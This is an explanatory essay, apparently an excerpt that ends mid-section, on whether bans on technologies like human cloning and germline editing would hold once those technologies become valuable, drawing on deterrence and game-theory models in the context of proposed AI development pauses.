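# Do bans on technologies that are not yet useful hold once the technologies become useful?

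## The argument, and what it means for a ban to hold

Many countries forbid cloning a person or making a baby from an embryo whose DNA has been edited. Scientists and fertility clinics have mostly obeyed. People who want governments to halt or slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence cite these bans as proof that humanity can refuse a technology. Critics answer that humanity gave up almost nothing in these cases, because hardly anyone stood to gain from a cloned or edited child. The dispute raises the general question of whether a ban that held while a technology was of little use will still hold once the technology becomes useful.

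A *ban* is a rule that forbids people to develop or use a technology. It may be a statute, a treaty, a condition on research funding or an article in a professional code. A *moratorium* is a ban that its makers intend to be temporary, whether or not they set an end date.

Human reproductive cloning produces a child with the same DNA as a living or dead person. In the standard method, a technician moves the nucleus of an ordinary body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed, and the resulting embryo grows in a womb. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was cloned this way. *The Scope and Nature of the Inquiry*, the opening chapter of a Cambridge book on human cloning, describes her as her mother's "biological replica".

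Germline editing, also called heritable genome editing, changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting person carries the change and can pass it on to descendants. Unlike cloning, it does not produce a genetic copy of another person.

Two related techniques are legal in many places. Somatic editing changes the DNA in some of a patient's cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Regulators have approved a treatment of this kind for sickle cell disease. Embryo testing reads the DNA of embryos made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) so that parents can choose which one to implant. It does not change the DNA, so parents can only choose from the embryos they have.

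Work on somatic editing makes editing tools more accurate, and work on embryo testing improves knowledge of which DNA variants matter. Germline editing would need both. A *precursor* is a permitted technology whose progress also makes a banned one cheaper or better. Precursors are the main reason to think that germline editing may become more rewarding than it has been.

### The precedents that advocates cite

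The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which opened for signature in March 2023 and drew more than 31,000 names, asked laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. "Society has hit pause on other technologies," it said, and a footnote gave the examples of human cloning, human germline modification, eugenics, and gain-of-function research (experiments that make a virus or bacterium more infectious or more deadly). Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) listed the bioengineering of humans, space weapons and weapons of mass destruction among the lines that humanity has declined to cross. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent people signed in 2025, cited the 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning alongside the treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and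 the ozone layer.

Other advocates do not cite cloning. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, bases the case on nuclear weapons, which nobody has detonated in a conflict since 1945. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt work on AI far more capable than people, deliberately choose technologies that people want. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be, and that every American state licenses hair stylists.

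These examples avoid the charge of citing worthless technologies, but most of the rules are not bans. A licence permits an activity under conditions. The critics accept that governments can slow a useful technology down and make it expensive, but they deny that governments can do without one altogether.

### The critics' argument

The fullest statement comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*. They have a stake in the matter: they wrote it for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and the essay closes by inviting software engineers to apply. They grant that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample" to their view that societies cannot choose their technologies. But cloning, they argue, would take decades or even centuries to give anybody a meaningful competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only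 about one human generation. A country that abstains has lost nothing yet. They do not discuss germline editing, though the same reasoning applies to it. In general form the argument runs:

1. A ban comes under strain in proportion to what someone would gain by breaking it or getting it repealed.
2. The technologies that advocates cite have so far offered little gain.
3. So the survival of these bans says little about whether bans on valuable technologies hold, or whether these same bans will hold later, if the technologies become valuable.

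The conclusion is only that the bans are untested, and an untested ban may turn out to be strong. Barnett and colleagues make a much bolder claim, that efforts to prevent a technology will fail whenever it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They cite several failures as support: nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them; Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated; and American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. They also cite Catholic monarchies' attempts to control the printing press, but they report that these failed to hold back Protestantism, which is different from failing to control presses. Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects the bolder claim outright and holds that people can still choose which technologies to push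 ahead of others. A reader can agree with Drago on this and still accept all three numbered statements.

Premise 1 needs evidence the most, even though it sounds like common sense. "In proportion" is a strong claim, and people sometimes keep rules that put them at a considerable disadvantage.

### Moratoriums that ended and moratoriums that stayed

Two years earlier, one of the same critics had used the cloning bans to make nearly the opposite point. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett divided moratoriums on technologies into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans. The first group included the voluntary 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research (splicing genes from one organism into another), the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, and a partial halt to genetic screening that the US Food and Drug Administration imposed in 2013.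 The second included the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which a treaty made law in 1963, and the moratoriums around the world on human cloning and germline editing. Barnett doubted that governments would ever lift the bans in the second group, "unless at some point it becomes infeasible to enforce them".

In 2023, Barnett worried that an AI moratorium would last too long. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, and cited Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy as a warning. The German government announced that moratorium for three months after the Fukushima accident of 2011, but it became part of a complete phase-out. Barnett still thought the prospect of gain would eventually end an AI ban, because any country that broke it could become immensely rich. Keeping a ban for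 more than a few decades would therefore plausibly take a global police state.

The two lists fit premise 1 fairly well, although Barnett did not draw them up to test it. Biologists had many uses for recombinant DNA and very few for a human clone. The 1963 treaty allowed states that gave up testing bombs above ground to continue testing them underground. But the lists contain only a handful of examples, with no rule for choosing them, and some are hard to classify. The nuclear moratorium broke down when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before the treaty. The scientists who called the 1974 halt wanted time to agree on safety rules, so its early end does not necessarily show that they gave in to temptation. Gain-of-function research is a problem for the advocates because the Future of Life Institute counted it among the technologies that society had paused, while Barnett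 counted its moratorium among those that soon ended.

### Two counterexamples

David Manheim, who argued for an AI moratorium in the same 2023 debate, answered a challenge to name a ban on a powerful technology that was useful and profitable in the short term. Manheim named human cloning and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, but admitted that neither was exactly what the challenger had in mind.

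Cloning meets premise 2, so it doesn't rebut the critics. Manheim mentioned its promise for science and medicine, but most of that promise lay in research on cloned embryos, which a ban on cloned babies does not prohibit. The ban is also patchier than Manheim's phrase "the world has banned" suggests. The UN declaration is not binding, and The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* reports that, as of 2015, Congress had failed to agree on any law against cloning.

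CFCs do not meet premise 2. When governments banned them, companies were selling them at a profit for a wide range of uses, and the replacements, as Manheim noted, cost more. CFCs are therefore a counterexample to the claim that only useless technologies stay banned. How strong a counterexample depends on how good the replacements were, because a manufacturer who cheated could gain only the difference in price, while everyone who obeyed still had refrigeration, which was worth far more.

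### Useful to whom, and compared with what

In premise 1, a technology is *useful* when it is worth a lot to some actor who could break the ban or get it changed, such as a government, a company, a laboratory, a couple who want a child or a bloc of voters. Its value to that actor can differ greatly from its value to society at large.

The research group AI Impacts ran into this difficulty when it looked for technologies that people had turned down. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* required that an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology, but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. Three candidates looked impressive. Geoengineering to cool the planet might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of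 dollars a year if it replaced coal. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives.

Yet AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says the biggest reason to doubt these cases is uncertainty about who could have profited from the benefits. Demand for vaccines was not changing quickly, so Pfizer and Moderna may have had little to gain from selling theirs two months sooner. The temptation in these cases might have been closer to $10 billion or closer to $1 trillion, so we cannot say how strong the restraint was.

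A technology's usefulness also depends on the alternatives. Barnett and colleagues argue that American nuclear power declined because people could get electricity from coal or gas instead. Likewise, a couple at risk of passing on a genetic disease can often avoid it by testing their embryos, so germline editing is useful to them only for what it adds to testing. A couple whom testing cannot help loses far more from a ban on editing.

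The gain that people expect from a technology puts pressure on a ban, even if they are mistaken. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that superintelligence is useful at all, because nobody can enjoy the benefits of a machine that kills everyone. They may be right, but a company that believes it can build the machine safely will still be tempted to build it.

### Four ways for a ban to fail

A ban *holds* if it stays in force and people largely obey it. It can hold despite a few violations, as the law against burglary does despite a few burglaries. If a ban fails to hold, that does not imply that the ban was wise or that ending it was a mistake.

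A ban fails most plainly by *repeal*, when the authority that made the rule withdraws it. It can also fail by *exceptions*, when the rule stays in force but lawmakers or regulators permit one use after another, until it forbids only what few people wanted. For example, a ban on germline editing that came to allow edits against severe disease, and then against moderate risks, would no longer forbid most of what it once did. An exception that was there from the start is not a failure, because it only defines what the ban covers. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, would allow medical AI under their own proposed ban.

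*Evasion* leaves the wording of the ban unchanged. People break the rule in secret, travel to a country that lacks it, or find a method that lawmakers did not foresee. A cloning law that forbids only the transfer of a nucleus into an egg can be evaded in the third way, because it does not cover newer ways of making an embryo from a reprogrammed body cell. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning*, Lo and colleagues therefore proposed to forbid implanting in any womb an embryo nearly genetically identical to a person living or dead, however the embryo was made.

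Finally, a ban can *lapse* when its term runs out, or the budget that contained it expires, and nobody renews it. This can happen without a majority in favour of the technology, as long as there is no majority for continuing the ban, so how a moratorium is set to end matters a good deal. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, sets conditions instead of an end date: the prohibition should stand until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and strong public support for letting them.

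### What would count as evidence

Both sides have tended to choose cases by outcome, with advocates citing bans that survived and critics citing bans that collapsed, so neither set of cases can show how a rise in value affects a ban. The informative cases are bans observed both before and after the forbidden thing became more valuable, and chosen because of that rise, whether or not the ban held.

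The rise in value also has to come from something the ban does not affect, such as a war, a jump in prices or progress in a precursor technology, because a ban can itself keep a technology from becoming useful. AI Impacts found this with geoengineering, where opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe, which is partly because opponents have stopped the experiments. Nuclear plants likewise stopped getting cheaper once regulation and protest kept companies from building many of them. In such cases the ban is partly the cause of the low value, so it would be wrong to attribute the ban's survival to luck.

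If people kept obeying a ban after such a rise in value, with no good substitute available, the critics would have to abandon premise 1 or greatly weaken it. If the ban failed within a few years, by any of the four routes, that would support premise 1. Human cloning has not yet tested the premise, because its value to anyone able to break the ban has barely changed.

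## Why a ban comes under strain when the banned thing gains value

Premise 1 of the critics' argument was that the strain on a ban grows in proportion to what someone would gain by breaking it. Economists and political scientists have a standard model of how a person decides whether to break a law, and another of how states decide whether to keep a treaty. Both models support the general idea that the strain grows with the gain, but not that it grows in proportion. The banned thing can become much more valuable with no visible effect on the ban, and the ban can then fail after a small further increase.

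### One violator and one law

The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Offenders, on this view, have the same basic motives as everybody else and differ only in their costs and benefits. Applied to a banned technology, the assumption means that a clinic, company or laboratory breaks the ban when

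*V* > *pF* + *S*

Here *V* is what the violator gains over the best lawful alternative, *p* is the chance of being caught and punished, and *F* is the penalty. *S* is the moral and reputational harm to the violator, which can occur even without a conviction.

In an example with invented figures, a fertility clinic could earn $100,000 from a forbidden procedure. The chance of conviction is 10% and the penalty is $2 million, so the expected penalty is $200,000. The owner would also give up $300,000 to avoid the guilt and the contempt of colleagues. Breaking the ban therefore costs $500,000 and brings in $100,000, so the clinic obeys. If the procedure improves and the gain rises to $1 million, while the law, the policing and the owner's conscience stay the same, the clinic comes out $500,000 ahead by breaking the ban.

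To deter it again, the government would have to raise the chance of conviction from 10% to 35%, or the penalty from $2 million to $7 million. Raising the penalty may work less well. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly think offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the punishment, and a clinic with $3 million in assets could not pay $7 million.

The gain could have quadrupled to $400,000 without changing the clinic's behaviour, so a single actor does not respond in proportion to the gain. Across many actors the response is more gradual, because some people mind breaking a rule much more than others. Suppose there are 1,000 such clinics, whose owners' moral and reputational costs are spread evenly between nothing and $2 million. None breaks the ban until the gain passes $200,000. At $250,000, 25 clinics do, and at $1 million, 400 do. If the gain had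 taken years to rise from $50,000 to $200,000, an observer would have seen every clinic comply throughout and had no warning of the violations to come.

The calculation also holds *p* and *S* fixed, which is generous to the ban. Once 400 clinics offer the procedure, an owner loses less standing by joining them, and a police force with the same budget can investigate a smaller share of the offenders. If those changes halved both the chance of conviction and every owner's moral cost, 900 of the 1,000 clinics would break the ban. (They could also go the other way, if the first violations caused a scandal and the government enforced the law harder.)

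Someone who wants a banned technology can lobby to change the law instead of breaking it. Lobbying costs money but carries no risk of prison. If a company thinks a $10 million campaign has a 5% chance of success, the campaign is worth paying for once a legal market would be worth more than $200 million to the company. For a large company with a reputation to protect, seeking repeal or an exception will often become attractive long before evading the ban does.

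### States that have only each other to fear

Because no police force makes states keep treaties, the main deterrent to cheating is the prospect that the other parties will stop keeping the treaty too. Game theorists model this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Two states have agreed not to use a technology. In each period, each state either abstains or uses it. If both abstain, each receives a payoff *R*. If both use it, each receives a smaller payoff, *P*. If only one uses it, that state receives *T*, for temptation, which is larger than *R*, and the other receives the lowest payoff. If there is only one period, each state does better by using the technology, whatever the other does, so both use it and receive *P*, although both would have preferred *R*.

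Repetition gives them a way out. Suppose that each state abstains for as long as the other does, and that after any cheating both use the technology for ever. How a state weighs the future depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the value to it today of one unit of payoff in the next period. An impatient state has a δ near 0 and a patient one has a δ near 1. Keeping the treaty brings *R* in every period, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating brings *T* once and *P* ever after, worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Keeping the treaty is at least as good as cheating when

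δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *T* = 4, the required patience is 1/3, or 0.33. If the technology improves and *T* rises to 10, the required patience is 7/9, or 0.78. The required patience rises towards 1 as *T* grows. These payoffs are again invented, but the direction of the change does not depend on them.

In this model, a period lasts as long as it takes the other side to discover the cheating. We can convert the thresholds into years by assuming an interest rate of about 5% a year.

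| *T* (cheating alone) | *R* (both abstain) | *P* (both use it) | Patience needed | How long cheating can stay hidden before it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | about 21 years |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.78 | just under 5 years |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.88 | about 2½ years |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | no time at all |

The two states hardly need inspectors while the technology is worth little. Once it becomes valuable, whether the treaty holds depends on how soon each would notice a violation by the other.

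Other states may also fail to notice cheating. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, derives the exact condition for a treaty to hold when each act of cheating is detected only with some probability. If that probability is one half, the patience needed at *T* = 10 rises from 0.78 to 0.88. Dasdan also proves that where this treaty fails, no other arrangement based on publicly visible signals can secure permanent restraint, provided that the other states cannot push a cheat's payoff below *P*. Trade sanctions might push it lower, so the result applies to treaties whose only penalty is their own collapse. The condition must hold for each party separately, so full compliance depends on whichever state is most tempted.

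The terms of a ban can also raise *T*. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development agreed between a leading country and one that is six months behind. Both stop improving their systems but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months, so a secret programme could make the same progress faster with each passing month. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it started cheating immediately, but only 5.74 months if it started after two years. The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

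Gan offers these figures as an example based on assumed payoffs, and they are not a forecast. The mechanism also applies to other bans. When a ban leaves a precursor (here, computing power) free to improve, the temptation to break it is likely to grow even if nobody's wishes change.

### When both sides would rather have the technology

A technology can also become more useful by raising *P*, the payoff when everybody uses it. In the table, raising *P* from 1 to 2 increases the required patience from 0.78 to 0.88. When *P* reaches 3, no state gains anything from mutual restraint. Above 3, both sides prefer universal use to a ban, so they no longer face a dilemma and can repeal the ban together without anyone cheating. Something like this may explain why the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research ended so soon. Once biologists had their safety rules, few saw a reason to go without the tool.

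The kind of value a technology gains therefore matters. A weapon is worth most to a state whose rival lacks it, so a better weapon raises *T* and may well lower *P*. A better medical technique raises *P*, because it helps patients in every country that adopts it, and one country's patients lose nothing when another's are treated. If germline editing became a good way to prevent disease, the theory implies that open repeal or a series of exceptions would be more likely than secret violations. A ban that ends by consent may have outlived its purpose, though the critics tend to describe every failed ban as a defeat for those who tried to restrain a technology.

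Believing that a technology is dangerous has the opposite effect, because it lowers *P*. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race for it, where racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both. The larger the advantage of winning, the worse the states must think the catastrophe would be before a mutual pause becomes stable. If they think it bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest, even if the other races. If they think it somewhat less bad, both would rather pause together than race, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so.

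In this model, a ban can become more secure even as the technology becomes more valuable, if fear of it grows faster than its value. Roussel and colleagues believe that fear is growing, and cite open letters and opinion polls. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The polls also measure what the public thinks, while the model's result depends on what governments think.

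### Treaties that require little

States comply with most of their agreements even though hardly anyone punishes violations, which is surprising if temptation matters as much as these models imply. In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, the political scientist Oran Young and others pointed to this record and concluded that enforcement matters little.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with their treaties but reject the conclusion that enforcement matters little. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75% of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts about as many wrong notes in each district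 and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras choose what they play, and hers may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn.

States choose their treaties in the same way, and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A proper comparison of treaties has to account for what Downs and colleagues call *depth*, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that most treaties are shallow, so states comply because cheating would gain them almost nothing.

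A model of two states that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100% illustrates why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from keeping the agreement. To sustain a cut of 5%, each state need only threaten two periods of renewed high tariffs, but even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

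Downs and colleagues had in mind treaties that negotiators deliberately deepen over successive rounds. A treaty also deepens, without any negotiation, when the technology it bans becomes more valuable. The text stays the same, but states now give up far more by obeying it, and the inspections and penalties are still the ones that seemed sufficient when states gave up very little. This is a stronger reason than anything in the record of compliance to doubt that a ban will keep working if states agreed to it when they had little use for the technology.

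The historical evidence in the paper is suggestive but thin. Polluters had made most of their cuts in CFC emissions before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. This somewhat weakens Manheim's counterexample, at least for the treaty's first years. Oil tankers are a better example, because the rules became stricter and compliance improved. From 1954 to 1978, an international limit on dumping oil at sea had little effect, and tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water and gave ports the power to detain ships that lacked a certificate. Once inspectors could see a violation from the dock and a single day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, nearly every owner complied, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space.

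Downs and colleagues concede that technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. This supports premise 1, since it means that compliance depends mainly on underlying incentives. They add that the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons had begun to weaken as the weapons became relatively cheaper.

The weakness in their argument is that a treaty's depth can only be estimated, because nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty. They admit that their own estimate is crude. They also suggest that the deep arms cuts at the end of the Cold War, which involved little enforcement, may not have been so deep, because the Soviet system that built the weapons had gone. That may be right, but anyone who reclassifies every case that doesn't fit as shallow will never find a deep treaty that held without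 enforcement.

### Do treaties change behaviour, or only select the willing?

Chayes and Chayes explain treaty violations differently. Downs and colleagues report their view that deliberate defiance is rare and that most violations come from vague wording, governments' lack of means to comply, or social and economic upheaval. If that is right, a larger gain from cheating should have little effect on compliance, and the violation condition applies to few violators.

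Downs and colleagues answer Chayes and Chayes with examples from trade. The European Community subsidised its oilseed producers, the United States set quotas on sugar, and Japan restricted imports of beef and citrus fruit, all under an agreement meant to open markets. These governments were rich enough to comply, and few of them claimed to have misunderstood what their partners expected. They protected domestic producers because those producers rewarded the politicians who did so. Chayes and Chayes may still be right about ordinary treaties, but their account is least reliable where states have a great deal to gain, as they do when a banned technology becomes useful.

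Researchers disagree about whether Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty changes how governments behave. A government that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments abroad for imports and other everyday transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that this promise made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) re-examined the data, which covered up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, and found that the share of countries with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they accepted the article. The IMF preferred governments to remove most of their restrictions before accepting, so those that accepted were largely governments that had already decided not to restrict payments. After a statistical correction for unmeasured differences of this kind,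 von Stein concluded that the commitment itself had little effect.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select governments that mean to comply and constrain them later. Only governments that mean to comply will sign, but circumstances change, and a government that has staked its reputation on a promise will try harder to keep it than one that never promised. A government may also change its behaviour early because it intends to sign, so the treaty is partly responsible for that change. They also found technical faults in von Stein's method. Without its correction for selection, the estimated effect in the second year after a country's last restriction was 16 percentage points, against 13 with the correction, so other choices in the model accounted for most of the gap between 27 and 13. Comparing signatories with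 similar countries that had not signed brought the estimate back close to the original.

Simmons and Hopkins have the stronger logical argument, since screening does not rule out constraint. Even the lower estimate of 13 points is not negligible. But neither side measured how much temptation the promise could withstand.

### Commitments that became costly

Two later studies come closer to that question because they look at states whose reasons to comply weakened after they had signed. Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, studied how states responded when the United States pressed them to sign agreements never to surrender Americans to the newly created International Criminal Court. The United States threatened to withhold military aid from those that refused. Members of the court had joined before this threat was made. Some gave in, but many refused and cited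 the court's moral value, and states with a strong rule of law at home stressed that they had made a commitment.

Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, returned to Article VIII and examined what happened when a country's government moved from right to left, and so presumably became less supportive of open markets. The promise then constrained the government less, but still had a significant effect.

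Pressure therefore weakens commitments, but many survive it. In the violation condition, *S* is real and, for some states, large. The pressure in both studies was moderate, though. Losing some military aid matters much less than losing a war or a major industry, and neither study shows what happens when *V* rises tenfold.

### How much a quiet period proves

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts a figure on how little the critics think the survival of the cloning bans is worth. Suppose that a ban is equally likely to be strong or weak. While the technology is of little use, a strong ban has a 99% chance of surviving a given period and a weak one has a 95% chance. The ban survives. The probability that it is strong is now

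0.99/(0.99 + 0.95) = 0.51

The observer started at 50% and has learned almost nothing, because both kinds of ban usually survive when nobody wants to break them. A failure would have been much more informative, since on these numbers a ban that collapses while there is nothing to gain is 83% likely to have been weak.

Suppose the technology becomes valuable, and a strong ban then has an 80% chance of surviving the period while a weak one has only 10%. If we again start with an even chance that the ban is strong, its survival raises that probability to 89%. It would take about fifty quiet periods in a row to justify the same confidence. Dozens of countries have quiet bans on cloning, but these don't count as dozens of separate tests because they are all quiet for the same reason, which is that nobody wants a clone.

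This result depends on the assumption that a weak ban has a 95% chance of surviving while little is at stake. Someone who thinks weak bans often fail even then, through neglect, careless drafting or the occasional reckless scientist, might put that chance at 60%. A quiet period would then raise the probability that a ban is strong to 62%, which is modest but useful evidence. The two sides disagree more about this number than about the logic.

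The most informative evidence is how people respond when the value rises while the ban is in force. Comparing people under the same ban at the same time also helps, because they differ in what they would gain by breaking it. If those with the most to gain obey as faithfully as those with the least, then penalties and conscience must be strong relative to the temptation. What companies spend on lobbying for exceptions, or what customers pay on the black market, also gives a rough idea of *V* before the ban fails. A count of violations does not, because the clinic in the first example would obey at a gain of $100,000 or $490,000 but break the ban at $510,000.

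## Why a ban may last anyway

A ban can last even after it stops being easy to keep. Legislators may fail to agree on repeal, or the ban may prevent the technology from becoming valuable. The temptation to use the technology may still strain a ban, but these factors affect how much temptation it takes to end one.

### Repealing a ban and renewing one

Repealing a statute requires the agreement of everyone with the power to block a change, which in the United States usually means the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president. Any one of them can therefore keep the statute in place. Political scientists call these actors *veto players*, and Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that policy becomes more stable as their number grows or their views move further apart.

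If a ban expires unless legislators renew it, the ban's opponents have the advantage. Suppose that each of three veto players has an even chance of favouring the technology in a given year, and that their views are independent. A permanent ban is repealed only if all three favour the technology, which has a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so the ban has an 87.5% chance of surviving the year. An expiring ban has only a 12.5% chance, because all three must favour renewing it. The gap is narrower in practice because veto players often belong to the same party or answer to the same voters. If they always agreed, either ban would have a 50% chance of surviving.

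*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that whether a temporary law is renewed depends on the permanent law that would apply without it, and on whether key legislators can accept that law. When a ban on a technology expires, the permanent law may permit the technology with few safeguards, so even a legislator who thinks the ban too strict may vote to renew it. A ban in an annual budget, such as the American restriction on germline editing, is further protected because few legislators will reject a whole budget over one provision.

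Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, expects legislators to extend most temporary bans. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), Heninger reasons that the coalition behind a ban will still exist when the ban comes up for renewal, while the industry that opposed it will have less money and influence. Repeal is hard even for a party that has promised it. Republicans campaigned for years against President Obama's health insurance law, but the most they achieved when they controlled the whole government was cutting one of its penalties to zero.

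Heninger calls laws with an end date uncommon, but Gersen (2007) finds in *Temporary Legislation* that they take up a significant part of Congress's agenda. Some last a long time, such as Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications. Lauenroth (2025) recounts in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* that Congress renewed it even after revelations that people at the FBI had misused it led to calls to abolish it.

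Neither of these laws is a ban. Intelligence agencies use Section 702 and will fight for it, and millions of people would have lost insurance if Republicans had repealed the Affordable Care Act. But if Congress repealed a ban on a technology that nobody has used, few of the ban's supporters would notice any difference in their own lives. A ban that enough people resent can also be repealed even when the law makes repeal difficult. Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, was part of the Constitution, so repeal required two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, yet it lasted only from 1920 to 1933.

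### Blame for harm and credit for benefit

Regulators can expect blame if they approve something harmful. AI Impacts observes that they get little credit for approving something that works well, and that nobody holds them accountable for good things they fail to approve.

Suppose a new treatment would save 1,000 lives and cause 10 deaths. The families of the ten can sue and talk to journalists. If the regulator refuses the treatment, most of the thousand will die without anyone knowing that it could have saved them. An official who expects 200 times as much blame for a death caused by approval as for one caused by refusal will count the 10 deaths as 2,000, more than the 1,000 lives saved, and refuse. If the treatment improves and would save 3,000 lives, the same official will approve it. Fear of blame can keep a ban in place long after the benefits exceed the harms, but a large enough benefit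 will overcome it.

The asymmetry also shrinks when the people harmed by refusal can see what they are missing. During the covid pandemic everyone knew what a vaccine was for, and Russia and China relaxed some rules and approved vaccines before Western regulators did. In military matters the asymmetry may reverse, since the public will blame a defence minister who gave up a weapon that the enemy then used. If the ban is a statute, elected politicians decide whether to lift it, and they can claim credit for a cure more easily than a regulator can.

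### Banning a technology before anyone depends on it

In 1980 the British historian of science David Collingridge described a difficulty now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, people could control it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, companies have invested in the technology and customers have arranged their lives around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that car makers put millions of dirty cars on the road before governments began to clean them up.

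Legislators who ban a technology early face less opposition, because no company has a factory to lose and no patient depends on a treatment. Most of the people who might benefit in thirty years don't know that they would, so they cannot form a lobby. Prohibition, by contrast, took away something that millions of Americans already enjoyed.

Early bans are also hard to pass, for much the same reason. Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that strong interest groups usually drive attempts to restrict a technology, and that few people with a stake in a technology are aware of it when they could influence it most. An industry that fears a new competitor is an exception. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy producers lobbied for the ban. Sandberg lists this among the less successful attempts at control, but it kept a cheap and popular food off the market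 for some sixty years, which suggests that a ban lasts longer when somebody profits from it.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares Collingridge's dilemma with forty years of experience and finds it less severe than he feared. Control has been strongest over scientific research, because public funders can attach conditions to their grants and researchers in a field tend to know one another. Biologists could therefore halt their own recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 before anyone had proved them dangerous. But that halt soon ended, so a ban that is easy to start won't necessarily last.

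Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge wanted decisions that people could reverse quickly and cheaply if they turned out to be mistaken, and a range of technologies to choose from. He did not conclude that governments should ban technologies early, and an early ban that is hard to repeal achieves neither aim. It also prevents the experience that would show whether the feared harms are real, so legislators may know little more about them after thirty years than when they passed the ban. Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not saying how to identify the people a decision affects. This is especially hard with an early ban, because many of the people who would have benefited from the technology will never know it.

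A related industry may also grow while a ban is in place. In 1996 Congress stopped federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Sandberg reports that private funders continued to support the research and that some states provided their own money to keep it from moving overseas. Similarly, a ban on germline editing does not stop IVF clinics and embryo-testing companies from growing. These businesses already have customers and could one day lobby for an exception.

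### How a ban can keep a technology from becoming useful

Producers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. AI Impacts describes the usual pattern, in which cost falls by a constant fraction each time total output doubles. If that fraction is 20%, the cost after *n* doublings is 0.8ⁿ times the original cost. For a medical procedure that costs $100,000 the first time, this gives:

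| Procedures performed so far | Doublings | Cost of the latest one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 1 | $80,000 |
| 16 | 4 | about $41,000 |
| 1,024 | 10 | about $10,700 |

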